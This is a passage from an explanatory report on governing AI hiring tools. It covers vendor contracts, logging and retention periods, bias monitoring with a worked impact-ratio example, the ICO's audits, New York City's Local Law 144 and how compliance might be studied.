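The plaintiffs say Eightfold gathers data from sources such as social media profiles and ranks people before any human sees their applications. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) mentions labels such as "team player" and "introvert". Eightfold replies that it only makes software that analyses what applicants provide, for the employer's internal use. It moved the case to federal court (MLex, *Eightfold AI removes privacy case to federal court*, 2026) and then asked the judge to dismiss it (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026).

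Much depends on which account of the data is right, because a vendor that adds facts the applicant never supplied looks more like a credit agency than one that only ranks the CVs an employer has received. In 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a view favourable to applicants, but it withdrew it in May 2025, according to FindLaw. The withdrawal did not change the act. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, still treated the question as open on 1 October, and the court does not appear to have ruled on Eightfold's motion since. Meanwhile, an American employer can ask its vendor whether any data comes from outside the application, and switch that source off.

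### What to put in the contract

EU and UK law requires a written contract with a processor. The processor must agree to act only on documented instructions, keep the data secure, get permission before subcontracting, help with individuals' requests, delete or return the data at the end and allow audits. These terms protect personal data, but the employer can't learn from them whether the tool still works. UK guidance therefore advises employers to agree with the vendor on testing and technical information as well.

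| Subject | Vague term | More useful term |
|---|---|---|
| Data use | "We may use data to improve our services" | The vendor uses applicants' data only to score them for this employer, unless the employer agrees otherwise in writing |
| Test results | "We test regularly for bias" | Every six months, the vendor supplies the number of people tested and recommended in each group, for each kind of job |
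| Model changes | "We may update the service at any time" | The vendor gives 30 days' notice, describes the change and keeps the old version available for six months |
| Audit access | "We will cooperate with reasonable requests" | Within ten working days, an auditor can submit test applications and export every score |
| Faults | No term | The vendor tells the employer within three working days of finding a fault that has changed scores |

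The notice period should also apply to any subcontractor whose language model the tool uses, since the subcontractor may retire a version without consulting the employer or the vendor. An employer with 40 staff probably can't change a large vendor's standard terms, but it can compare vendors' terms before choosing one and leave unsuitable features switched off.

A ruling in the Workday case shows why the contract term on test results matters. In May 2026 a magistrate judge decided that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, recommend that companies arrange their own tests in this way. That is sensible for a company that expects to be sued, but it may leave a buyer with a vendor whose only tests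 are secret. The contract can require a separate test that the vendor runs for its clients.

The same judge found that the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. But some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. A contract should therefore specify which company keeps each record and which one responds to requests from applicants or courts.

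### What to log, and for how long

The log should allow someone who wasn't involved to work out what happened to an application. For each application, it should record the CV as the tool received it, the tool's version and any written instructions, the score, the threshold that day, who opened the file, the final decision with its reason, and the outcome of any challenge. The employer should keep data on sex, ethnicity and disability in a separate file that recruiters can't open.

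A language model may score the same CV differently on a second run, so the employer has to save the original output. The employer can test the log simply by picking one rejected application from six months ago and asking the analyst to explain the result from the log alone.

The minimum periods for keeping records vary:

| Rules | How long to keep records |
|---|---|
| US federal rules for private employers | One year, or until the end of any discrimination case |
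| California, civil rights regulations | Four years |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Three years |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | At least six months for the tool's automatic logs |
| UK data protection law | No fixed period, but no longer than necessary |

A company that kept everyone's records for California's four years would probably break the UK rule, but it can set a separate period for each office. When that period ends, it can delete the names and CVs and keep the number of people in each group who applied and the number who passed, which is all it needs to follow a trend.

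### Regular reviews, updates and complaints

How often an employer should calculate impact ratios depends on how many people apply. If 100 men and 100 women apply each month and a tool passes half of each group on average, chance alone will put the ratio below 0.8 about one month in nine, and the owner would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

For a job like this, the analyst can look each month for sudden changes in the average score, the pass rate, the number of missing scores and the number of overrides. Every quarter, the owner can review the ratios and override rates by group, along with a sample of rejected applications. A job that attracts thousands of applicants a month needs its ratios reviewed monthly.

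When a vendor updates a tool, the employer should check the new version separately before it goes live. The employer can keep a fixed set of, say, 500 past applications, run them through both versions, and compare who is recommended as well as how many. If each version recommends 200 people but 60 of the 200 are different people, 30% of the recommendations have changed, and the employer should ask why.

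A tool can also get worse when nobody has altered it, because the applicants have changed. The employer may have advertised on a new website, or applicants may have started using chatbots to add every keyword in the job description. The analyst should therefore log such events next to that month's figures.

Complaints can reveal faults that the figures miss, such as a test that applicants can't finish with a screen reader. Complaints often go to a recruiter, the vendor's helpdesk or the data protection officer, so all three need to send them to one register, where the owner can see when several people have reported the same problem. Since June 2026, UK employers have had to acknowledge a data protection complaint within 30 days, though a fault that causes rejections every day needs a faster response.

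### A ratio that falls from 0.88 to 0.76

Suppose the company uses an online test with a fixed pass mark to screen applicants for its Los Angeles call centre. Each quarter, 800 men and 800 women take it.

| Quarter | Men who passed | Women who passed | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 400 (50%) | 352 (44%) | 0.88 | 2.4 |
| April to June | 400 (50%) | 328 (41%) | 0.82 | 3.6 |
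| July to September | 400 (50%) | 304 (38%) | 0.76 | 4.8 |

The dates of the tests show a sudden decline. Women's pass rate was 44% until the middle of May and has been 38% ever since. The vendor updated the test on 16 May, so the second-quarter figure averages results from the two versions, which makes the decline look slow.

To check whether the update was the cause, the analyst rescores the January to March answers with the current version. The men's pass rate is still 50%, but the women's is 38.5%, a ratio of 0.77. Because the answers are the same, the update explains nearly all of the fall. If the ratio had stayed at 0.88, the analyst would have looked instead at who was applying and how the company was advertising.

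In July the ratio was still above 0.8, so a company that checked only whether the ratio passed would have done nothing. But a fall of 0.06 in one quarter was reason enough to look at the weekly figures, and a company that did so would have found the cause three months earlier.

In October the company should stop using the new version to reject people and return to the old one that day. It should also use the old version to rescore all 1,344 people the new one has rejected, men as well as women. At least 72 women would probably pass. Recruiters can consider anyone who passes for current vacancies or, if the company has filled those, for the next ones. Everyone the new version passed keeps their result, unlike the firefighters in *Ricci*. The company should still take legal advice first, because a gap between men and women prompted the change.

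The vendor might reply that the new version predicts performance better, with a correlation of 0.33 instead of 0.30. The company should ask how many employees that figure comes from, and whether the vendor can keep the improvement without the gap. Until it has an answer, it can reasonably use the old version, although that version's smaller gap probably wasn't due to chance either (z = 2.4). If the vendor has withdrawn the old version, recruiters can read every application themselves. The call centre gets about 123 a week, so this would take roughly ten hours at five minutes each.

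### Conditions for suspending a tool

An employer should decide what will trigger a suspension before the tool goes live, when no manager is waiting for a vacancy to be filled. For the call-centre test, the conditions might be:

- an impact ratio below 0.8 in any quarter, with a z of at least 1.96;
- a change to the model that the vendor did not announce;
- more than 5% of a random sample of rejected applicants wrongly rejected;
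- disabled applicants unable to complete the test, with no other route open to them;
- missing logs that the vendor can't restore within a week.

The tool can keep scoring people during a suspension, as long as nobody sees the scores, so that the analyst can test a correction on new applicants. The company also needs staff who can do the work without the tool. An employer that cut its recruitment team after buying a tool may be unable to switch it off, whatever its policy says.

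From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require employers to stop using a high-risk tool, and to inform the vendor and the regulator, if they have reason to think it threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework add

Most of the work in this section fits within a management system, an organisation's regular cycle of setting policy, doing the work, checking it and correcting it. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assign responsibilities for its AI, assess risks and effects on people, carry out internal audits and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, including event logs, monitoring and the division of responsibilities with suppliers and customers. An employer without a compliance department may find the list useful even if it never seeks a certificate.

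NIST's framework is looser, and an employer can adopt parts of it. Its most useful advice here is to decide how much risk is acceptable, monitor suppliers' models as well as one's own, and make someone responsible for switching off a system that doesn't perform as intended. Neither document contains a minimum impact ratio or correlation with job performance, so the employer has to choose its own numbers.

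For an ISO certificate, the outside auditor examines a sample of the organisation's procedures. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller audit each year. The audit need not cover a tool's results. In the Los Angeles example, a certified vendor could have assessed the risks of the May update, recorded its approval and released it, and still have lowered women's pass rate by six percentage points.

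A certificate may also not cover the tool the employer wants to buy, because the certified organisation chooses which activities to include. The organisation can exclude controls too, if it gives reasons. A buyer should therefore ask for the certificate's scope and the "statement of applicability", which lists the controls the organisation uses and explains why it left out the others.

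## Whether guidance changes what employers and vendors do

An ISO certificate shows that a company has procedures for managing AI, but not that its recruiters follow them. Regulators and researchers have looked for signs that guidance changes what companies do. The evidence covers voluntary guidance, advice from a regulator that has seen a company's documents, and a law with daily fines.

### Guidance that nobody enforces

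The clearest experiment comes from software development, not HR. In 2018, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 11 short ethical dilemmas from working life to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computing, and did not mention it to the rest. The instruction made no detectable difference to participants' decisions.

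With 168 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect, and people may behave differently with a real product and a real manager. The code also consists of general principles, while much HR guidance consists of specific tasks. An instruction to calculate an impact ratio for each job is easier to follow than an instruction to avoid harm, and someone else can check whether it was done. The result is a reason to doubt that publishing principles is enough, but it is weak evidence about checklists.

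HR surveys cover the adoption of AI much better than the safeguards around it. The ICO quotes a survey of 1,000 UK HR and recruitment staff by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely. Some of them may have meant rejections based on yes/no questions about the right to work, which the ICO doesn't count as automated decisions. Others may automate rejections lawfully, with notices and a route to appeal, but the 37% figure doesn't distinguish them from employers that provide neither.

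In a June 2025 poll of 1,342 US managers for ResumeBuilder.com, about a third of those who used AI to manage people had received formal training in using it ethically. About one in five often let it make decisions without human input. Like Resume Genius, ResumeBuilder.com sells CV services and benefits from publicity about AI at work.

Even a well-designed survey could give misleading results, because employers can misjudge their own practice. Most of the 37 employers the ICO contacted for its 2026 report believed that a person was making their hiring decisions, but the ICO concluded that 16 of them were probably leaving some of those decisions to software. An employer that made this mistake would sincerely answer "yes" if a survey asked whether a person reviews the tool's results.

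### Vendors that accepted the ICO's advice

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO audited companies that make recruitment tools. The companies had agreed to take part. Auditors read their policies and design documents and interviewed their privacy and technical staff, so the ICO learned things that no survey would have revealed:

- Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics.
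- Several vendors guessed candidates' sex and ethnicity, often from their names, to test for bias. The guesses were not accurate enough for that purpose, and candidates often didn't know about them.
- One company's privacy notice promised to keep profiles for a year, but the year restarted whenever a profile changed, so the company kept most of them indefinitely.
- One vendor had not formally tested its tool's accuracy before launch and relied on its being "at least better than random". The ICO noted that the tool gave only indicative grades, which recruiters could correct, but said this standard would not usually be enough for a tool that makes decisions alone.

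The ICO also found good practice. One vendor built a separate model for each client, trained it only on that client's candidates, and collected no more than ten years of anyone's job history.

The ICO made 296 recommendations. Vendors accepted 97% of them and partly accepted the other 3% (about nine), though the report's summary says they accepted all of them. Vendors rated the audits 9.7 out of 10 for improving their understanding of the privacy risks in their tools.

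To accept a recommendation, a vendor had to set out an action in its reply to the ICO, which is much easier than rebuilding a product. A vendor that has volunteered for an audit also has little to gain from refusing its advice in writing. The 97% acceptance rate therefore shows that vendors were willing to agree, and perhaps that the ICO's recommendations were reasonable.

There is much less evidence of action. The ICO followed up only with certain vendors that had significant outstanding risks, and confirmed that they had "undertaken work towards" its recommendations. A vendor that had drafted a new retention policy but deleted no data could fit that description. The ICO did not say how many recommendations vendors had completed, either then or when it mentioned the follow-up again in *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), which announced its later work with employers.

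One audited vendor, Sapia.ai, says in *ICO Recommendations for AI Tools in Recruitment* that it has implemented every recommendation specific to its platform. That may well be true, but the claim comes from the company's own website, and a vendor that had done less would have no reason to publish that.

The auditors also wrote 42 optional advisory notes, which appear to be the 42 suggestions the ICO has since released. Two of them suggest that a vendor assess the risk of clients using its tool alone to make recruitment decisions, then require human review in its contracts and supply training materials. When the ICO looked at employers in 2025, it found that many were probably using tools this way. The ICO names neither the vendors nor the employers, so outsiders can't tell whether the vendors that received this advice had passed it on.

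### What the ICO found at 37 employers

The ICO contacted 37 employers during 2025 and heard from all of them, 16 in online meetings and 21 by email, according to the *Introduction* to its 2026 report. Some demonstrated their tools, and many supplied privacy notices and impact assessments. Participation was voluntary, and the ICO describes the work as "not an audit or investigation", though it reserved the right to act on serious breaches.

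The ICO judged that 16 of the 37 were probably making solely automated decisions about candidates. Practice on the other safeguards was uneven:

| Safeguard | Common weakness | Better practice |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | Managers barely looked at low-scoring candidates | Managers weighed successful candidates' answers as well as their scores |
| Notices | General wording, or a link to the vendor's policy; little about how the tool worked or what followed from its score | Several employers had a privacy policy written for recruitment |
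| Review of a rejection | Usually no clear route; one employer told candidates of the right but had no way to handle requests | Two employers offered a review, as a general way to settle disputes |
| Bias checks | Many employers had not fully assessed whether results were biased | A few checked results regularly |
| Impact assessments | Some employers had no full assessment before they started, and many assessments lacked required content | Others had completed one in advance |

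The ICO's summary of key findings calls the employers that regularly reviewed outcomes "outliers", but its chapter *Fairness, bias and discrimination* says "many employers" asked vendors about bias tests, ran trials or monitored results. Both can be true if most of these employers had only asked the vendor. An employer that only asks has followed part of the guidance, but it still doesn't know how the tool affects its own applicants.

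Employers did better on some points. They typically offered disabled candidates another route, often a phone interview, and some had switched off functions that recruiters didn't need. The ICO saw no hiring managers using unapproved tools and took this as a sign that good practice was growing. Such growth is hard to establish because the 2024 audits covered vendors, so the ICO had no earlier figure for employers. A head of recruitment is also unlikely to know if a manager pastes CVs into a chatbot.

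The 37 employers are not typical either. The ICO looked for employers through web searches and customer stories on vendors' websites, then checked their privacy notices and careers pages for signs of automated decisions. As a result, 16 out of 37 is probably too high an estimate for all employers that use such tools. The notices may also look better than average, since an employer that never mentions automation was less likely to be chosen.

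The findings suggest that publishing guidance is not enough. The ICO had said for years that a decision still counts as automated if a person only gives it a token check, yet many of these employers seem to have misjudged their own process. The law requires an impact assessment for high-risk uses of personal data, but some employers had begun without one. The ICO didn't establish whether they had misunderstood its guidance, interpreted it to suit themselves, or not read it.

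All 16 employers agreed to act on the ICO's recommendations. According to the ICO's *Next steps*, it wrote to each employer with a set date for improvements and asked for information showing that they had been made. This follow-up appears to be stronger than what the vendors received. But the ICO published the employers' promises on 31 March 2026 and does not appear to have reported since on what they changed.

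The ICO could report what employers changed without naming them. For example, a statement that 12 of the 16 now send rejected candidates individual reasons would be better evidence than all 296 accepted recommendations. It still wouldn't show that the letters caused the change, because UK law changed in February 2026, while the ICO was finishing its work. An employer may have added safeguards because its lawyers said automated rejections were now easier to justify.

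### A legal duty that few employers visibly met

New York City's Local Law 144 adds a penalty of up to $1,500 per violation per day. For *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students, the same group Consumer Reports described, check the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed pages of 391 employers. The students searched between 24 October and 9 November 2023, about four months after enforcement began. They found that 18 employers had posted a bias audit, 13 had posted a notice to candidates, and 11 had posted both.

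Among the 267 employers with jobs open in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit. It would be easy to conclude that 95% were breaking the law, but the researchers explain why nobody can know. An employer needs an audit only if its tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment, and the employer decides for itself whether that is so. The researchers list seven reasons why a search might find nothing:

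- The employer doesn't use such a tool.
- It uses one but hasn't heard of the law.
- It uses one and has decided that the law doesn't apply.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit and has decided not to publish it.
- It sends its notices by email or post.
- It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

Some of these are lawful and some are not. The researchers call this situation, in which the public can see who has complied but can't tell whether anyone else has broken the law, "null compliance".

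The missing number is how many of the 267 used a tool the law covers. The 14 audits could mean almost anything, depending on that number:

| Share of the 267 using a covered tool | Employers that needed an audit | Share of those that posted one |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2% | 14 | 100% |
| 10% | 27 | 52% |
| 25% | 67 | 21% |
| 50% | 134 | 10% |

Even these figures are uncertain. Two more audits turned up when Consumer Reports emailed the employers, so the students may have missed others. One employer had published an audit with a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool, so the figures may include companies that are doing more than the law requires.

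Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, which the researchers could not check. In some of the notices the students found, companies said they were not covered because they did not rely *solely* on their tool. That alone does not exempt them, because the law also covers companies that give a score more weight than any other factor.

One employer said that, to comply, it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City. This is the clearest change in behaviour reported in the study, but it rests on the employer's word and does not show whether the company's applicants were better off.

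Employers have a financial reason not to publish an unfavourable audit. The maximum penalty for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could support a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more. Before the study began, one employer had taken down an audit showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, and it did not reply when the researchers asked about it. Auditors in the companion interviews described clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. If this is common, published audits are more favourable than audits overall, and they also vary in quality.

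The employers in the study mostly offer professional jobs, because the researchers drew many of them from companies that had hired Cornell University graduates. Warehouses and call centres may behave differently. The search also took place when auditing was a new business, but Gerchick and colleagues were still finding few reports a year later, so a slow start doesn't fully explain the small number.

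Wright and colleagues would reduce the uncertainty by extending the law to cover any system that scores or ranks job seekers, however much the employer claims to rely on it. The EU's AI Act largely does this. Under such a rule, an outsider could ask whether an employer uses a ranking system without needing to know what recruiters do with the list. Wright and colleagues would also require employers to send their audits to one public collection. A drawback of the wider scope is that a company whose staff read every CV would need an audit too.

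### The State Comptroller's check on the city

The law's weakness might matter less if the city investigated employers itself. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 in an audit published in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

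The responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results.

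The 17 potential breaches are unproven. They may not involve 17 different companies, so they can't be turned into a rate of 53%. The comparison is better evidence about the city than about employers, because two public bodies looked at the same documents and one found far more potential breaches. According to DLA Piper, the city's reviewers had not used their own formal workbook for such cases or consulted the city's technology office.

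Timko and Schmidt explain that the 32 employers came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had searched for published audits. These were the employers most visibly trying to comply, so even an accurate count of faults among them can't show how many other employers needed an audit and never got one.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, and complaints rarely reached it. The city's 311 helpline misdirected three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. Applicants who never received a notice are also unlikely to complain, because they have no way of knowing that a tool ranked them.

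In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But so few complaints got through that it would probably have seen little evidence either way. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including clearer instructions for complaints, better staff training and closer reviews of published audits. It declined to study why complaints are so rare, look for violations beyond those reported in complaints, or fully investigate the potential breaches the Comptroller had found.

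Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller later concluded that the department has this power but rarely uses it. The Comptroller is more likely to be right, because its staff interviewed the department and reviewed its procedures, and the department blamed a shortage of resources for its approach.

In January 2026 DLA Piper expected more investigations and higher penalties, and WilmerHale has since predicted the same, but New York City does not appear to have announced a fine under Local Law 144 this year. If an employer has a 1% chance each year of being fined $1,500 a day for 60 days, the expected annual cost of ignoring the law is $900, which is probably less than the cost of most bias audits. Because the law is weakly enforced, New York's experience doesn't show what employers would do if they expected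 an inspection.

### Why nobody knows whether candidates fare better

All this evidence is about documents, procedures and what companies say about them. The ICO says its 2026 work did not cover outcomes. *Null Compliance* concludes that the way the city runs Local Law 144 makes it impossible to know whether discrimination has fallen, either at one employer or across the job market.

Other evidence makes it uncertain whether employers with better procedures treat candidates more fairly. Pymetrics adjusted its models to remove disparities, as guidance recommends, but 82 positions still showed adverse impact. Employers can add human review to every decision, but Wilson and colleagues found that reviewers adopt the tool's preferences.

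A law can reduce bias in tools while making hiring less fair. Suppose a tool recommends Black applicants at 0.85 times the rate for white applicants, and the employer drops it to avoid publishing an audit. Recruiters go back to reading the first 200 CVs that arrive, the ratio falls to 0.70, and Black applicants lose interviews. Wright and colleagues accept that they can't say whether fewer algorithms would mean more discrimination or less. No law requires employers to publish the same figures for decisions made without a tool, so candidates can't compare the two.

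The studies also don't compare real companies that received guidance with similar companies that didn't. McNamara and colleagues had a control group, but their participants made imaginary decisions. The ICO, the Comptroller, and Wright and colleagues studied real companies, but only at one point in time. Even if every employer the ICO visited had perfect notices, that wouldn't show that the ICO's guidance was the cause.

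### What a better study would need

Research on other rules shows that such a study is possible. In 2006 Denmark began requiring firms above a certain size to report pay separately for men and women. Morten Bennedsen and colleagues compared firms just above the size limit with firms just below it, before and after the change. The pay gap narrowed by about two percentage points in the firms that had to report, mainly because men's pay grew more slowly. That reporting alone changed an outcome is some encouragement for New York's approach. But the Danish researchers had official records of everyone's pay, and nobody holds equivalent records of job applications.

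Researchers could also study Colorado's law, which applies from 1 January 2027, by comparing employers there with similar ones in a neighbouring state that has no such law. They need figures from before that date, so little time remains to collect them. The law has no size threshold, so they cannot compare employers above and below one, as in Denmark. Large employers that hire in both states may also change their practice everywhere, which would make the law look less effective than it was.

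Studies should measure who gets an interview or a job across the whole hiring process, not only at the step that uses the tool. Researchers could do this without employers' help by sending pairs of invented applications that differ only in the name. This avoids the problem of null compliance, because researchers don't need to know which employers use a tool.

Suppose employers contact 25% of applicants with typically white names and 23% of those with typically Black names, and good guidance would halve the gap to one point. A study comparing guided and unguided employers would need about 230,000 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, even if every result were independent. The experiment that Bommasani and colleagues used as a check sent about 83,000. Each invented application also takes a recruiter's time, and the method can't easily cover jobs that require applicants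 to play games or record an interview.

Employers' own records are much larger and include all real applicants. But to tell a fairer process from a change in who applied, researchers would need applicants' sex, ethnicity, age and disability, which many people don't state, and some measure of their qualifications. They would also need to know how the people hired performed, because otherwise replacing the tool with a lottery would look like a success.

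Few employers will hand over such records voluntarily, and those with the worst results have the least reason to. Regulators have more power to obtain them, and they could learn more from inspections they already plan. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had been choosing and paying their own pollution auditors, as employers in New York do with theirs. In a two-year experiment, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors reported more truthfully than auditors under the existing rules, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

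A regulator could do something similar with hiring tools. It could identify 200 employers that appear to rank applicants automatically, inspect 100 chosen at random in the first year and the rest in the second, and ask all 200 for the same records at the start and after 12 months. The second group would show what happens without an inspection. The European Data Protection Board, whose members will examine automated recruitment decisions in 2027 according to Privacy Track, could run this comparison across several countries. Two hundred employers would be enough to show whether inspections lead to proper notices and impact assessments. Changes in who gets hired would be harder to detect and would require large employers with thousands of applicants each.
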